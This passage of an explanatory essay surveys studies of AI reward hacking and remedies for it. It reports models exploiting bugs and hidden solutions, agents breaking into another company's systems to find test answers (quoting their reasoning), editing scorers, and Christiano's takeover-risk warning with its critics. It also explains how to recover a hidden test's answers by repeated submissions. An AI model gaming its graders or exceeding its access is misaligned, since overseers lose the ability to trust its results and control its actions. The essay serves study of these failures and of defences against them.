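The average across the four types was 17.2%, and individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model that resisted one exploit did not necessarily resist another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of series.

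In separate tests of five models by Roth and colleagues, most models cheated more when puzzles were made harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In series of ten games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always used it again. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in every model but didn't eliminate it. An earlier study by the evaluation group METR found that such instructions made a negligible difference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*.

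The rates were much higher in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offered seven agents optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. Two language models judged whether each improvement was genuine. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with individual agents ranging from 20.8% to 76.1%. GPT-5.4 reward-hacked in 50% of its runs, compared with 8.5% in the text games. The two studies define and detect hacking differently, but a gap this large suggests that a model has no single rate of cheating.

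Similar behaviour occurs in real software tasks. Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model tested looked for the answer on the hardest problems, and considers this a shortcut the models learned in training. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported that some language models told to beat a strong chess engine tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

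In August 2026 Anthropic tested how far such habits spread by deliberately training a version of its Claude model on badly designed graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But researchers could get it to do things it had previously refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

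### How graders differ from game engines

A grader and a game engine both use a stand-in for what people want, and both repeat their errors. An opponent who exploits a chess engine has to learn its weaknesses, but a program that trains against a grader or an engine can find the errors simply by getting better at scoring. The boat program had no information about how CoastRunners awarded points. It tried many actions, and training reinforced the ones that scored well.

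The comparison with game engines is weaker in one respect, because exploits of a test are harder to notice. When Mercilous checkmated Crafty, Crafty's programmer could see that it had lost. When a program games a test, the program passes, so developers can discover the problem only by checking the work in some other way, as Gao and colleagues did with the gold model. Many real tasks have no gold model, and the checks that exist are also imperfect.

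A chess opponent also has to play by the rules. Levy could lock the pawns, but he could not edit the program's evaluation function during the game. An agent with access to a computer may be able to change its tests or the record of its results. Improving the scoring formula doesn't stop this unless the designers also prevent the agent from altering the scorer.

Game theory does not offer the same protection either. An equilibrium strategy in poker is safe because one player's loss is the other's gain and the rules fully define winning. A developer and the model it is training are not playing such a game, because the developer wants useful work and no one has written a complete rule for what counts as useful.

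### Christiano's warning and its critics

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks this problem could lead to disaster. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

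Christiano's main example was a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's solutions. The agents had recognised that this was outside the task. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes their reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

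Christiano stressed that any probability he gave was a subjective opinion. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He described the preceding months' developments as extremely alarming.

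The economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote the Korea Times article, blames the same training methods but sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. In his view, companies have produced a "distorted intelligence" by optimising models for faulty measures such as user approval and test scores. He recommends simpler measures and models limited to particular fields.

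Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that every prominent incident happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and the agents faced impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. The article accepts that training had rewarded undetected cheating, but describes the models as dangerous tools rather than agents acting on their own wishes.

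Both sides therefore agree that training on flawed scores teaches models to cheat, but they disagree about whether developers can correct the scores quickly enough as models improve. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but that he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Acemoglu makes a stronger case for narrow fields than for simple measures. Limiting a model to one field reduces the number of policies it can use, and Skalse and colleagues recommend this reduction as one protection. But simplifying a measure can easily make it hackable, as the attic proxy shows.

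### Secret tests, changing rules and extra judges

One remedy is to keep the scoring rule secret. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) keeps part of the scoring secret in its 38 tasks. The agent can read one scorer, and in some tasks edit it, but a separate evaluator recalculates the result on data the agent never sees. If the visible score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the agent has probably gamed the visible scorer.

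A hidden test gives less protection each time someone uses its score to choose between programs. Suppose a secret test has 100 yes-or-no questions and entrants see only their total number of correct answers. An entrant can submit one set of answers, then change a single answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After at most 101 submissions, they know every answer. Organisers can slow this down by limiting submissions or reporting rounded scores. Developers who want a reliable hidden test should keep its results out of training altogether.

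Changing the rules at random can also help, but only if the rules have different flaws. Suppose a grader picks one of three rules at random for each task, and honest work succeeds half the time. A cheat that works under only one of the rules succeeds a third of the time, so honest work is the better choice. If the cheat works under two of the rules, it succeeds two-thirds of the time and is again the better choice. For a program that maximises its average score, the three rules are equivalent to one fixed rule, their average.

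The same is true of using several judges. If each of three judges misses a cheat 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they all miss the same cheats, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring unanimous approval also means rejecting more good work. If each judge passes good work 95% of the time, again independently, only about 86% of it gets past all three.

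Combining different kinds of check therefore makes sense. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language-model judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did. But a language-model judge is also a fixed, imperfect scorer, and Roth and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable and expensive. A judge that reads an agent's work may detect a trick that a test misses, while a persuasive but false explanation is less likely to affect a test's result.

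Developers can also patch the score after finding an exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies ways to correct a proxy reward with feedback. It shows that a repaired reward is not hackable when the only policies compared are the one it scores highest and a reference policy. This lets a developer check before deployment that the new model is no worse than the reference. The result doesn't cover other policies the model might learn if training continued. Libratus could calculate good replies to the bets that exposed its weaknesses, but the designer of a grader usually has to guess what the next exploit will be.

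### What a fixed rule is good for

Each of these remedies loses something that a fixed, public rule provides. Entrants in the Traveller tournament needed to know the construction rules before they could design a fleet. If organisers change the rules without warning, people who prepared honestly lose their work along with those who found a loophole. If the rules are drawn at random for each entrant, two entrants can also receive different grades for identical work.

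A public rule is also easier to check. Anyone can recalculate a score, challenge a mistake or show that the organisers treated one entrant differently. Outsiders can also find flaws, as Crafty's opponents did, though some will exploit them before reporting them. With a secret rule, entrants have to trust the grader, and an error that marks down good work may go unnoticed for as long as one that rewards cheating.

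Organisers can keep most of these benefits by announcing the standard in advance and hiding only the test cases. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden cases before the contest and release the cases afterwards, so that entrants can confirm nobody altered them. If the rule needs a patch, organisers can wait until the round ends and announce the new version before the next one begins. Scores from the two rounds will not be directly comparable unless someone regrades the old work under the new rule.

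This compromise suits a contest better than the training of a powerful model. A contestant who finds a loophole may win one undeserved prize before the organisers close it, but a model can exploit the same loophole thousands of times during training and carry the behaviour into its later work. The case for stopping as soon as a loophole appears is therefore stronger in training, even though stopping makes the scores harder to compare.
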